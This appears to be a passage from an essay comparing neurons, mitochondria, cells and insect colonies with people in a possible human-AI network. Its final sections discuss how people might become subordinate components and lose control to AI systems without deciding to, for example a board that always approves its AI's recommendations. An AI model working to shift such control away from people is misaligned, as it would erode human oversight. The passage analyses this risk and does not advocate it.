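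Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen published the best-known modern count in 1997, using the brains of 94 Danes who died aged 18 to 93. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) summarises their finding that the neocortex, which is most of the human cortex, had about 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men. The number fell by 9.5 per cent over the whole age range. That is a loss of about 85,000 neurons a day, but only about four in every million.

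Even this figure may be too high. Each brain could be counted only once, so the estimated loss comes from comparing people born decades apart, and people of the same age differ by far more than that loss. The totals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares this count with two others, neither of which showed any decline with age. Walløe and colleagues also describe a count of eight people aged 94 to 105, seven of them women. These eight had as many neurons as women in their late sixties and seventies, but people who live that long may have started with more.

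Neuron loss is heavier in some parts of the brain. A study of 19 men found no overall loss with age in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, but a 40 per cent loss in one of its lobes, which deals with posture and walking. Rodents seem to lose more neurons than people. *Age-related neuronal loss in the rat brain* reports that rats lose 20 to 30 per cent of their neurons by the age of 12 or 22 months, though infections may have contributed. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell stripe patterns reveal a differential vulnerability and resistance* describes normally ageing mice that lose many of their Purkinje cells, the large branching neurons of the cerebellum. In one 25-month-old mouse, most of the cerebellum had few left.

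A surviving neuron may also do less than it used to. In the 19 men, Purkinje cell bodies shrank by a third with age, and the cerebellum's white matter shrank by about a quarter. Walløe and colleagues cite counts that found a normal number of neocortical neurons in people with severe Alzheimer's disease, although other researchers have found severe losses in particular areas. If those counts are right, a person can lose most of their memory while keeping nearly all their cortical neurons.

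### Mouse neurons in rats

In 2013, Lorenzo Magrassi, Ketty Leto and Ferdinando Rossi tested whether neurons last a lifetime because they have a built-in lifespan that happens to match the animal's. They took cells that were about to become neurons from mouse embryos and transplanted them into the brains of rat embryos, because rats live longer than mice. The mouse cells carried a gene for a glowing green protein, so the researchers could find them years later.

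The grafts survived in about a third of the rats. In those rats, the grafted cells became several types of neuron and connected with the rats' own neurons, but stayed as small as typical mouse neurons. The researchers concentrated on Purkinje cells, which are a hard test because many die in normal ageing. Gizmodo reports that mice lose about 40 per cent of their Purkinje cells long before dying of old age, while this breed of rat loses about 10 per cent.

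According to Yong, mice of the donor strain live for about 18 months on average and 26 at most. The transplanted Purkinje cells lived as long as the rats did, about 30 months on average and 36 at most. The longest-lived cells therefore outlived the longest-lived mice by 38 per cent. Richards's figure of twice the normal lifespan, in *Neurons Live Longer in New Brains*, comes from comparing the longest-lived rats with an average mouse. The neurons' branches thinned with age, and Richards mentions signs that they were working less well.

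Mouse neurons are therefore not programmed to die at the age when mice usually die. Magrassi told Yong that neurons "may survive forever" if the body stays alive, but the evidence covers only 36 months. The biologist Judith Campisi, who was not involved in the study, was not surprised by the result, since most people die with most of their neurons intact.

Human cells did not survive as well. In *Cell-Autonomous Processes That Impair Xenograft Survival into the Cerebellum*, Magrassi, Nato and colleagues (2022) describe transplanting the precursors of human neurons into unborn mice and rats. The animals' immune systems destroyed the grafts about a month after birth, but the same cells survived in mice with severely weakened immune systems. The likely explanation is that a young immune system learns to tolerate proteins it is exposed to early on, and that mouse neurons mature fast enough to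 produce their adult proteins in a rat during this period, while human neurons do not. A neuron can therefore live longer than its species' normal lifespan only in a host whose immune system does not attack it.

### How a neuron becomes hard to kill

Jiang, Chen and Zheng point out in *Global Reprogramming of Apoptosis-Related Genes during Brain Development* (2021) that young peripheral neurons die without nerve growth factor or a related protein, but mature ones barely react to the loss. Mature neurons survive unless something damages them badly.

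This resistance comes from changes at almost every step of the death pathway:

| Part of the pathway | What it does | What changes as neurons mature |
|---|---|---|
| BIM and related proteins | Start the process | A small RNA, miR-29b, blocks five of the eight |
| BAX and BAK | Make the mitochondria leak | BAX falls and BAK almost disappears |
| BCL-2 | Restrains BAX | Rises |
| APAF-1 | Helps the leaked cytochrome c activate caspases | Almost disappears |
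| Caspases | Cut up the cell's proteins | Several types fall |
| XIAP | Blocks caspases | Rises almost fourfold |

*RISC in PD* describes work from 2011 in which neurons from four-week-old mice had much more miR-29b than neurons from five-day-old mice. Adding miR-29b to young mouse neurons was enough to protect them from the loss of nerve growth factor, DNA damage and a third kind of stress.

Most of the other changes in the table come from *Diverse maturity-dependent and complementary anti-apoptotic brakes safeguard human iPSC-derived neurons* (2022). Wilkens, Hoffrichter and colleagues grew human neurons in a dish from reprogrammed adult cells and exposed them to various poisons after 5 and 30 days of development. The older neurons survived several of the poisons better, including one that disrupts the cell's calcium balance, but did no better than the young ones against rotenone, which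 damages mitochondria and causes oxidative stress. This fits *Cell death in glioblastoma and the central nervous system*, which describes oxidative stress as an exception to mature neurons' resistance. Even mature neurons have few defences of their own against it and depend on neighbouring astrocytes.

The rise in XIAP is less certain than the rest. Jiang and colleagues studied gene activity in mouse brains up to birth and found that the gene for XIAP became less active. The two studies cover different species and stages, and Wilkens and colleagues found that the activity of this gene can be a poor guide to how much XIAP a cell contains.

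The best evidence that these brakes matter to the whole animal comes from BAK. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into RNA and joins selected segments of the copy. *Regulation of alternative splicing and polyadenylation in neurons* explains that neurons include a tiny extra segment in the RNA for BAK. The segment contains a stop signal, so the cell destroys the RNA instead of making the protein. Zheng Lab's *Neuronal longevity* reports that when researchers deleted this segment from one of a mouse's two copies of the gene, BAK rose only in the brain, more neurons died, and the mice died young. Mice with no BAK at all are healthy, so these mice died because their neurons failed to switch BAK off.

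The Zheng Lab also found that cortical neurons start to become resistant before they form synapses, so a neuron doesn't have to make useful connections first. This may be because a human neuron has to live for months before it is part of a working circuit.

### What the body does when food runs out

The body protects the whole brain as well as its individual cells. *Diverging metabolic programmes and behaviours* describes how it does this during starvation. The liver's store of carbohydrate runs out after about a day without food. The body then breaks down muscle and turns some of the protein into glucose, much of it for the brain. After about two days, it relies increasingly on ketone bodies, which the liver makes from fat and the brain can use as fuel. This slows the loss of muscle.

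The brain therefore shrinks much less than the rest of the body when food is restricted. *Brain More Resistant to Energy Restriction Than Body* reviews eight studies, the only ones among 2,804 screened publications that measured both brain and body well enough to compare them. The studies covered mice, rats, gazelles and people on restricted diets lasting from four days to more than a year. In all eight, the brain changed little and the body changed a lot.

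This protection has limits. In *Establishment of a Murine Chronic Anorexia Nervosa Model*, mice starved until they lost 20 per cent of their weight kept a cortex of normal size. In mice that lost 25 per cent and stayed at that weight for weeks, the cortex was about 14 per cent smaller. The researchers measured volume, so the neurons may have shrunk rather than died.

*The effects of graded levels of calorie restriction* suggests that the order in which a starving mouse uses up its organs may partly reflect how well each organ can regrow. If this conjecture is right, starvation would be good evidence that bodies protect what they can't replace. But a simpler explanation is that a starving animal needs its brain to find food, and would need it just as much if neurons grew back in a week.

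### Why a replacement would not do

A new liver cell can take over from an old one just by being the same type of cell, but a new cortical neuron would also need thousands of synapses, connected to the right partners at the right strengths. The old neuron acquired these over years of experience, and they are not encoded in its genes, so even a perfect genetic copy would lack them.

Most of the brain also has no supply of new neurons. Losing a neuron there means losing everything it does that its neighbours cannot cover, so it is more likely to be worth maintaining than a cell that could be replaced.

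Adult brains can accept transplanted neurons. *Postmortem Studies of Fetal Grafts in Parkinson's Disease* reviews autopsies of patients who had received neurons from fetuses. In one patient, some of the transplanted neurons were still alive 24 years later. But the neurons were meant to supply dopamine, a chemical that the patients' brains lacked, and nobody expected them to reproduce what the lost neurons had learned.

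The idea that brains keep their neurons to preserve memory is plausible, but it has gaps. Biologists often give this explanation without testing it, as Zheng Lab does. It also does not easily explain why neurons begin to resist cell death so early, because a neuron without synapses has no learned connections to protect. And since people can lose tens of thousands of neurons a day without noticing, the typical neuron cannot contribute much that others do not.

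The rules for keeping neurons probably only have to work well on average. Losing one neuron hardly matters, but replacing them all every year, roughly as the liver does with its cells, would presumably destroy most of what a person had learned. Neurons' general resistance to death prevents that.

### Neurons that adult brains remove

If the brain keeps neurons because their connections are hard to replace, neurons should be more likely to die where the brain keeps making new ones. Adult rodents add new neurons in two regions, the hippocampus and the olfactory bulb, which processes smell. *Neuronal survival in the brain* reports a high rate of neuron death in these regions, and many of the new cells die within weeks.

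Researchers disagree about how many neurons die, at least in the olfactory bulb. *Adult Neurogenesis Reconciles Flexibility and Stability of Olfactory Perceptual Memory* cites evidence that very few die in standard laboratory conditions, when the animals have no particular smells to learn about. Cells that receive fewer sensory inputs are more likely to die.

These deaths fit the idea, but they are weak evidence for it because the cells are young as well as replaceable. They may be going through the kind of selection that other neurons go through around birth. The cells that survive this selection are a better test. In the olfactory bulb, mature cells of this type still have a small chance of dying. *Sparse Firing and Connectivity in Neurogenesis Improve Pattern Separation and Memory* says that mature cells in the hippocampus also die, apparently depending on their age and activity. So even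 mature neurons may be more likely to die when new ones can replace them.

The same paper simulates a hippocampus that replaces some of its mature neurons. The program ranks the neurons mainly by how much their connections differ in strength, a rough sign of how much they have learned, and replaces only neurons in the bottom tenth. This rule is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement, but it shows how a brain could renew itself without losing much of what it had learned.

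Fruit flies are a harder case, because their brains remove damaged neurons that they largely cannot replace. In *Culling Less Fit Neurons Protects against Amyloid-β-Induced Brain Damage*, Coelho, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) gave flies a human gene for amyloid-β42, the main component of the plaques in Alzheimer's disease. Damaged neurons in these flies display an unusual version of a surface protein called Flower. If a neuron displays much more of it than its neighbours do for long enough, a gene called azot switches on and the neuron dies.

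The flies did worse when these neurons survived. Flies making amyloid lived for 40 days on average, compared with 52 for flies with the amyloid gene switched off. When the researchers also suppressed azot, the average fell to 20 days, and the flies' brains had 57 per cent more of the holes that appear as tissue degenerates. An extra copy of azot reduced the holes by 30 per cent and restored the flies' walking and long-term memory. The researchers saw no increase in cell division, so the flies improved without new neurons to replace the ones they lost.

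Coelho and colleagues suspect that damaged neurons stop healthy neighbours from growing into the space they occupy. If so, these neurons were harmful, and being hard to replace did not protect them. A neuron's survival also depends partly on the condition of its neighbours, since a damaged neuron survives when the cells around it are equally damaged.

This result comes from flies with an artificial disease, and it doesn't extend to every kind of damage. A protein linked to Huntington's disease set off the same culling, but one linked to Parkinson's disease did not. Blocking cell death by another method also damaged the flies' brains and impaired their walking, but had no clear effect on their lifespan.

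### The condition for protection

The evidence best supports a conditional version of premise 2, in which brains protect components that are both useful and hard to replace. The fly neurons were hard to replace but harmful, and they died. Many neurons born in adult rodents also died; they could have become useful, but there were others to take their place.

In the mice with weakened immune systems, Magrassi and colleagues also found that human glia, the brain's support cells, spread through the cerebellum and displaced the mice's own. The mouse glia had been functioning, but the human glia outcompeted them. The researchers describe no such displacement of neurons.

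The condition is inferred from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. Nobody has measured what individual neurons contribute, or how hard each would be to replace, then tested whether those measurements predict which neurons survive. The molecular brakes protect nearly all mature neurons, regardless of their function, and start working before a neuron has done anything useful.

A direct test would be to give a mature cortex a steady supply of new neurons that could quickly acquire what the old ones have learned. If the condition is correct, natural selection would maintain the brakes less strongly, and they might weaken over many generations. Within a single lifetime they might well stay on, because they develop as a neuron matures, whether or not a replacement is available.

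## What happens to the parts of cells, bodies and insect colonies

A mature neuron usually lasts as long as its brain, but the claim that integrated systems preserve their components is meant to hold generally, not just for brains. The other integrated systems that biologists know best are complex cells, animal bodies and insect colonies, whose parts all descend from organisms that once lived independently.

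### Kin and strangers

When separate organisms become parts of a new individual, biologists call the change a transition in individuality. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reviews the main examples. A bacterium began living inside another cell, and the pair became the ancestor of every cell with a nucleus. Much later, some cells with nuclei formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members work without reproducing. The first transition is called egalitarian because the partners were unrelated, and the other two are called fraternal because the parts are kin.

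Kinship can make self-sacrifice pay in evolutionary terms. A worker ant or a skin cell gives up offspring of its own and helps relatives to reproduce instead. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours this:

b · r_sib > c · r_off

Here b is the number of extra siblings that the help produces, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. The two r terms measure how closely the helper is related to those siblings and to its own offspring, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones.

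| Whom the helper raises | r_sib | r_off | Helping pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of the same body | 1 | 1 | b > c |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 0.5 | b > c |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.5 | b > 2c |
| Strangers | 0 | 0.5 | never |

Apart from new mutations, all the cells in a body are clones of one fertilised egg. A skin cell's descendants die with the body, but the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm carry the same genes, so those genes can reach the next generation whether or not the skin cell survives. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* points out that bodies whose cells cannot live alone have evolved only from groups of cells that form by cell division, which makes all the members clones.

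Body cells cooperate because they are clones of one another, but this does not protect them. Natural selection can favour a cell that dies whenever the body is better off without it, because its clones benefit.

Unrelated partners cannot gain in this way. Each has to get something for its own lineage, usually because the other does something it cannot. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) adds that the partners' reproductive interests have to align and that offspring have to inherit both partners together. Rainey also considers whether people and AI systems could form a new individual.

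### What became of mitochondria

Mitochondria, which supply most of an animal cell's energy, descend from that bacterium. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) dates the merger to about two billion years ago. Nearly every known organism whose cells have nuclei still has mitochondria or a reduced version of them, so they look like a good example of a system preserving a component.

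*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that 1,000 to 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus as the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria became an organelle, a specialised compartment of the cell. Bacteria typically have genes for thousands of proteins, while the most gene-rich mitochondria known have genes for 66. In people and yeast, genes in the nucleus encode about 99 per cent of the different proteins in mitochondria. The rest of the cell makes these proteins, and the mitochondria import them. Mitochondria still work, but they can no longer live on their own, so they count as reduced.

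A component that cannot survive alone can still help determine whether the system around it survives, as mitochondria do in animal cells. Chen and colleagues compared the mitochondria of eight species and found that 192 of the 852 protein families in human mitochondria were missing from the other seven. The 192 include proteins involved in programmed cell death, and much of this machinery probably joined the mitochondria after animals had branched off from other forms of life. When the protein BAX makes a neuron's mitochondria leak, the whole neuron can die.

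The lineage of mitochondria has lasted two billion years, but individual mitochondria are much shorter-lived. Cells break down worn-out mitochondria and make new ones by growing and dividing those they have, so an eighty-year-old neuron runs on much younger mitochondria. In most animals, the young inherit mitochondria only from their mother, so those in a sperm cell leave no descendants, however well they work. Bourke lists inheritance from one parent among the arrangements that limit conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes.

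### Cells that lost their mitochondria

*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism from the guts of animals such as chinchillas. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, sequenced its genome and found no sign of a mitochondrion. They looked for the proteins that move material into mitochondria and for the short sequences that direct proteins there. To check their method, they also looked for proteins of the Golgi apparatus and found many, although nobody had seen that compartment in this organism either. They cannot exclude a mitochondrion made entirely of unfamiliar proteins, but they have no evidence of one.

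*Monocercomonoides* lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by breaking down sugar, and perhaps the amino acid arginine, in the main body of the cell. Other organisms in similar places also get their energy without mitochondria but keep reduced mitochondria for other purposes. The most important is usually assembling iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need, including some that copy and repair DNA. Biologists had widely thought this function made mitochondria indispensable.

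An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for a different assembly system, SUF, which appears to work outside the mitochondria. Karnkowska and colleagues propose that this made the mitochondrial system dispensable. The lineage lost that system and eventually the mitochondria themselves.

The substitute alone was not enough, however. *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, a free-living relative, has the same SUF system but still has a reduced mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the organelle's one remaining function, supplying small chemical groups to a cycle that regenerates methionine, one of the building blocks of proteins. The oxymonads, the group that includes *Monocercomonoides*, do not have this cycle. The paper suggests that moving into animals' guts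 may have led them to lose the cycle, after which they no longer needed the organelle.

Novák and colleagues found no convincing mitochondrial proteins in two other oxymonads either, which suggests that the group had lost its mitochondria by about 100 million years ago, when it began to diversify. By then, the lineage had had mitochondria for well over a billion years. The oxymonads' ancestors almost certainly had them, because the reduced mitochondria of the oxymonads' relatives are rich in proteins from the group of bacteria that gave rise to mitochondria, as *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* reports.

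Losses like this are extremely rare. Chen and colleagues doubt another proposed case, *Skoliomonas litria*, because it still has several proteins typical of mitochondrial membranes. Plastids, the organelles that include chloroplasts, also descend from free-living bacteria, and in 2016 Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only two well-documented cases of an organism losing them. Both were parasites. One could rely on its host for what the plastid had made, and the other had kept duplicates of the plastid's chemical pathways elsewhere in the cell.

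Even a minor function can preserve an organelle. In the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*, the reduced mitochondria produce no energy and probably assemble no iron-sulphur clusters. They apparently survive because they make sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts.

These cases fit the condition suggested by the evidence on neurons, that a component is safe while it is both useful and hard to replace. They also suggest that a component with several functions may be safe as long as one of those functions has no substitute. But researchers reconstructed the order of events in the oxymonads from a few living species, and they have no second confirmed loss of mitochondria to check it against. The loss also took many generations, like the loss of eyes in cavefish, so it does not show a cell removing mitochondria it had been using.

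### Turnover and simplification in bodies

Cells in the same body have very different lifespans. An adult has roughly 25 trillion red blood cells, which last about four months, so the body must replace around 200 billion of them a day. Including other blood cells and the lining of the gut, it replaces about 300 billion cells a day.

Most of the neurons in the same body last for life. Neurons and red blood cells come from the same fertilised egg, so kinship cannot explain why their fates differ. A better explanation is that red cells are easier to replace. Bone marrow can produce a new red cell in about a week, and the new cell works as well as the old one because red cells store no learned information.

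Mammalian red blood cells also lose parts as they develop. Each cell expels its nucleus and gets rid of its mitochondria, and its main remaining job is to carry oxygen. Without a nucleus, it cannot make the proteins it would need to repair itself, which is partly why it wears out.

Less extreme simplification is common in bodies. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, found significantly fewer kinds of internal part in the cells of animals and land plants than in free-living cells that have nuclei. This may be because the body takes over tasks such as feeding, defence and reproduction, so much of the equipment inside each cell becomes useless and natural selection favours cells that do not devote resources to it. The comparison supports the pattern more directly than this explanation. As with the cavefish's eyes, some parts might have disappeared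 just because selection no longer maintained them.

McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, treats this simplification as one of three long-term trends. The other two are that organisms have gained more levels of organisation and that the parts just below the level of the whole have become more varied. A body can therefore gain new types of cell while its cells become simpler inside.

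Schneider uses the term "dissolvence" for a related loss, in which parts that combine into a whole with new abilities lose some of the freedom they would have had separately. In her example, cells have fewer ways to act once they belong to a body, while the body processes information more efficiently. People who form a community likewise give up some of the freedom they would have had in anarchy.

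McShea's finding differs somewhat from dissolvence, because McShea counted structures inside cells, whereas Schneider describes the options open to a part. A violinist in an orchestra must follow the score during a concert, but they lose no skill by doing so and can go home afterwards. A red blood cell, by contrast, cannot grow its nucleus back. Communities also give people options that hermits lack, such as playing in an orchestra, so it is harder to say whether a person has lost freedom overall.

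Dissolvence can still lead to lasting reduction if people lose abilities they stop using. This is part of why Schneider worries about people relying on chatbots.

### Wounded ants and evicted drones

Sulis (2023) argues in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics* that insect colonies and brains handle information so similarly that researchers could study colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems. In both, many small units interact without central authority. But this resemblance does not make a colony keep its members for life, so a similar resemblance between brains and networks of people and AI would not be enough to establish premise 3.

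Some colonies do look after injured workers. Matabele ants, which live in sub-Saharan Africa, raid termite nests and often lose legs in the fighting. Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2017 that the raiders carry injured nestmates home, where many recover and join later raids. Nestmates also lick the wounds, which makes the injured more likely to survive. The raiders usually leave the most severely injured behind, so the help goes mainly to ants that can work again.

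The main job of drones, the males in a honeybee colony, is to mate with young queens, usually from other colonies. Workers feed the drones during the mating season. In autumn, when the colony has to start living on stored honey, the workers stop feeding them and drag them out of the hive to die. The drones are healthy and are the workers' brothers, but by then they contribute almost nothing and still need food, and the colony can raise new ones in spring.

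Most workers are neither rescued heroes nor outcasts, but they are reduced, because they rarely reproduce. A honeybee worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Since the queen mates with many drones, most of the workers in a hive are half-sisters. This gives a worker the following degrees of relatedness to the males that the colony might raise:

| Male | Relatedness to the worker |
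|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 |
| A half-sister's son | 0.125 |

A worker passes on the most genes by laying eggs herself, but she also benefits genetically if the other males are the queen's sons rather than her half-sisters'. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, a behavior biologists call worker policing. Bourke describes it as an important way of keeping colonies stable. Other workers therefore partly enforce a worker's reduction, whereas the simplification of body cells may just save resources.

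Birch (2012), in *Collective action in the fraternal transitions*, emphasises how redundant the parts of bodies and insect colonies are, and suggests that coercion makes this redundancy possible. Redundancy also makes any one part less valuable. Losing one worker hardly affects a colony of a million, and a new worker, unlike a new neuron, can take over without inheriting what the old one had learned.

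### Killing cells to prevent cancer

Bodies also have to stop their parts from reproducing at the expense of the whole. A body's cells start as clones, but they pick up mutations as they divide, some of which make a cell multiply faster than its neighbours. Bourke argues that this hardly mattered in the earliest bodies, which had few cells, but became a serious risk as larger bodies evolved. Cancer can be thought of as a partial reversal of reduction, in which a cell regains the freedom to multiply that its free-living ancestors had.

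Bodies prevent many cancers by killing cells that might cause them. When a cell's DNA is damaged, a protein called p53 can stop the cell from dividing or trigger apoptosis. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells that survive. About half of human cancers have mutations in the gene for p53. BCL-2, which restrains BAX in neurons, is named after a lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. In that lymphoma, too much BCL-2 keeps alive cells that would normally die.

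A body that preserved every cell would therefore be in great danger. Bodies can also tolerate killing some harmless cells by mistake, because they can usually replace them. Mature neurons are also an exception here, since they no longer divide and very rarely form tumours. This may partly explain why the brain can make them so resistant to death, though that is a conjecture.

Some cancers outlive the body they began in. Rainey describes transmissible cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells spread from one animal to another and evolve as separate lineages. These cells have escaped from an integrated whole but still need other animals' bodies to live in.

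Heylighen's comparison of rule-breakers with cancer cells is risky. Killing a suspect cell makes evolutionary sense because the cell's clones benefit and the body can grow another, but a person has no clones to benefit and cannot be regrown.

### How the choice of example affects the answer

Biology offers examples for almost any prediction about what a collective intelligence would do with people. Optimists can cite neurons, mitochondria and the ants that carry their wounded home, while pessimists can cite red blood cells, *Monocercomonoides* and honeybee drones. A single honeybee colony can supply both kinds of example, since the workers expel the drones in autumn but share food and warmth with one another all winter.

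The answer also depends on whether the example concerns a lineage or an individual. Cells have kept mitochondria for two billion years while routinely destroying individual ones. The destruction is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether they personally will survive.

Preservation looks more common than it has been because the components we can easily study are the ones that remain, while parts that a lineage lost long ago may leave no trace. Biologists could tell that *Monocercomonoides* had lost its mitochondria because almost all related organisms still have some version of them.

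McShea compared free-living cells with the cells of animals and land plants and found that the cells of animals and plants were simpler. The breadth of this comparison makes it less vulnerable to selective choice of examples. Reduction also occurs well beyond body cells, since mitochondria have lost most of their genes and honeybee workers have largely lost the ability to reproduce. Reduction is easy to mistake for full preservation because the reduced component is still present and working.

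## Where people differ from neurons

Premise 3 claims that a network of people and AI systems resembles a brain in whatever respect leads brains to keep their neurons. The biology suggests that mature neurons survive because they are useful and hard to replace, and because they have evolved molecular mechanisms that restrain cell death. Many differences between people and neurons are irrelevant to these reasons for survival. Of the relevant differences, some make people safer than neurons and others make them less safe.

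### Selection among wholes

Brains evolved to protect their neurons because whole animals competed to reproduce. The planetary network did not evolve through such competition, which is why David Sloan Wilson doubted that it should be compared to an organism.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI systems may come to depend on each other so much that natural selection acts on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see. AI systems already affect who finds a partner, a job or a place in education. People train AI systems, which then change how people behave, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide things. In one possible future, people would supply the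 energy and the reproduction, and AI would be the information hub.

People and AI would form a new individual only if the combination itself varied, reproduced and passed on its traits. Dependence alone would not be enough. People depend on language for most of what they do and pass it on to their children, but in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* Rainey counts it among the inventions that have changed human evolution without creating a new unit of selection.

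A simple rule could bring this about. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposed that children's AI devices could receive copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices. If every family did this, and some pairings of family and AI left more surviving grandchildren than others, those pairings would become more common. Selection would then be acting on the pair.

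The 2026 paper describes three routes to such an individual:

| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the human-AI combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms its own evolving lineages, which enter partnerships with people | It could, if people became reliably tied to these lineages |
| Inherited AI | It passes from parents to children under a stable social rule | Yes |

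Today's language models fit the first route. Each new version keeps improvements from the last, but no human-AI combination has offspring that resemble it. Even if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, Rainey would consider this a borderline case. On the second route, AI lineages could develop interests that conflict with people's, so the partnership would need something like policing or a free choice of partners. Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. Parents already hand down devices and set up their children's accounts, but children do not inherit their parents' AI by any stable rule. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict any of this.

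Companies may be closer than families to evolving as units. They vary and compete, though they do not ordinarily reproduce. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system stored a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could then copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff. A fast-food chain already does a little of this with manuals. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects that they would keep people "insofar as they comply" with the routines. This is still speculative. Schönfeldt also discusses replicating organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, but acknowledges at the start that it is unclear how people and replicating AI could come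 to evolve in this way.

Some researchers think people joined a larger evolutionary unit long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model by Andersson and Czárán in which a closed human group and its culture together form a simple organism. On their account, such groups existed more than half a million years ago. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that the parts of a new individual lose the capacity to reproduce independently. People have not lost it, so by this stricter standard the transition never took place. Even if Andersson and Czárán are right, their groups are weak evidence for premise 2, because a tribe could only be made of people and so had to keep them.

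The lack of selection among networks counts against premise 3 because it removes the main reason to expect protection like a neuron's brakes. It doesn't show that people are in danger, because programmed cell death also evolved through selection among whole organisms.

Even if the transition took place, people would not necessarily be better off. Rainey points out that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition, and that the lineage that starts one may not end up in charge. People could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created AI "would confer no protection". Hochberg is less worried, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that the change need not be threatening, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But it is the whole that becomes stable, and a network that became more like a brain in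 this respect might well keep the human lineage going for a very long time while people had less and less say.

### Interests

Neurons, as far as anyone knows, don't feel or want anything, whereas people suffer, object to how others treat them, and have rights that courts can enforce.

Herbert Spencer, who did much to popularise the comparison between societies and organisms, thought that perhaps the most important difference between them was that every member of a society feels, whereas in an animal only one kind of tissue does. His 1860 essay *The Social Organism* begins with four likenesses. Societies and organisms both grow, become more complex, develop parts that depend on one another, and outlive those parts. Spencer then lists four differences, the last of which is feeling. He plays down the other three, which are that a society has no definite shape, that its members are not physically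 joined, and that they can move around.

Spencer also held that a society has no consciousness of its own. He argued that an animal's parts rightly serve the whole because the whole animal can be happy or miserable. Since a society can't be either, it has no welfare that could justify sacrificing its members, and "the State is to be maintained solely for the benefit of citizens". By the same reasoning, if a network of people and AI systems feels nothing, the fact that it would run better without people doesn't justify discarding them.

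This would be less clear if a global brain were conscious. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) discusses whether people and AI could form a single mind, which is different from forming a single unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration, from people using AI as a tool to people and AI jointly maintaining and revising a shared record of events that informs everything they do. Shi classes the highest level as "not established". Someone may be unable to find their way without a navigation app, but the app is still an external aid.

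Shi's criteria concern how a system organises information, so a network could meet them without feeling anything. If the network did feel, the people in it would presumably go on feeling too, and their interests would still count alongside the network's.

Spencer weakened his own argument by claiming that people in laborious occupations feel less than educated people do. He gave no evidence for this, and it is a convenient belief for an educated man. His argument protects people only if those in charge recognise their feelings.

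People have interests, which gives them a far stronger moral claim than neurons have. But states, which have no feelings of their own, have often sacrificed their citizens. Interests do have practical effects, because people who object can strike, sue or vote, and neurons cannot. Yet objections also count against keeping people as components, since an employee who bargains and sometimes refuses is harder to coordinate than software that does neither. People's interests therefore protect them in practice only if they have the power to make others listen.

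### Control

At present people do have that power, because they build, own and regulate the network, whereas neurons did not design the brain and cannot regulate it. This is the biggest difference in people's favour. In the farm example, people are both the horses that the tractor could replace and the farmers who decide whether to replace them.

It also means that people do not have to rely on the network's resemblance to a brain. Voters and legislators in many countries have chosen to support people who will never work again. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey and Hochberg hold a similar view, that the future of the relationship between people and AI depends less on the technology than on societies, governments and institutions. Heylighen sees an advantage in government as a means of control, because voters can replace a government that works badly, whereas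 nobody can replace the global market. Shi wants people and institutions to remain accountable for what AI systems do, and users to be able to reject or delete what those systems record.

However, people do not exercise this control as a single group. A company's owners and its warehouse staff are all people, and the owners can decide to run the warehouse without staff. A network that people controlled completely could still disconnect most of them.

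People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that a transition involving AI would be hard to recognise, because AI starts out as a familiar and apparently subordinate tool. If the combination of people and AI did become an individual, control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate it. For example, a board of directors that had approved every recommendation from its AI system for ten years would still have the legal right to refuse, but the directors might no longer know enough about the business to tell when they should.

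### Life outside the network

A neuron cannot survive outside the brain, except in a laboratory dish. People can live without AI, and almost every adult alive today has done so. A person removed from the network therefore wouldn't necessarily die.

People are more likely than neurons to survive removal from a network, but their place in it may be less secure. A company can dismiss someone without ending their life, so it has less reason to hesitate. Threatening to leave also helps only people whose departure would hurt the network.

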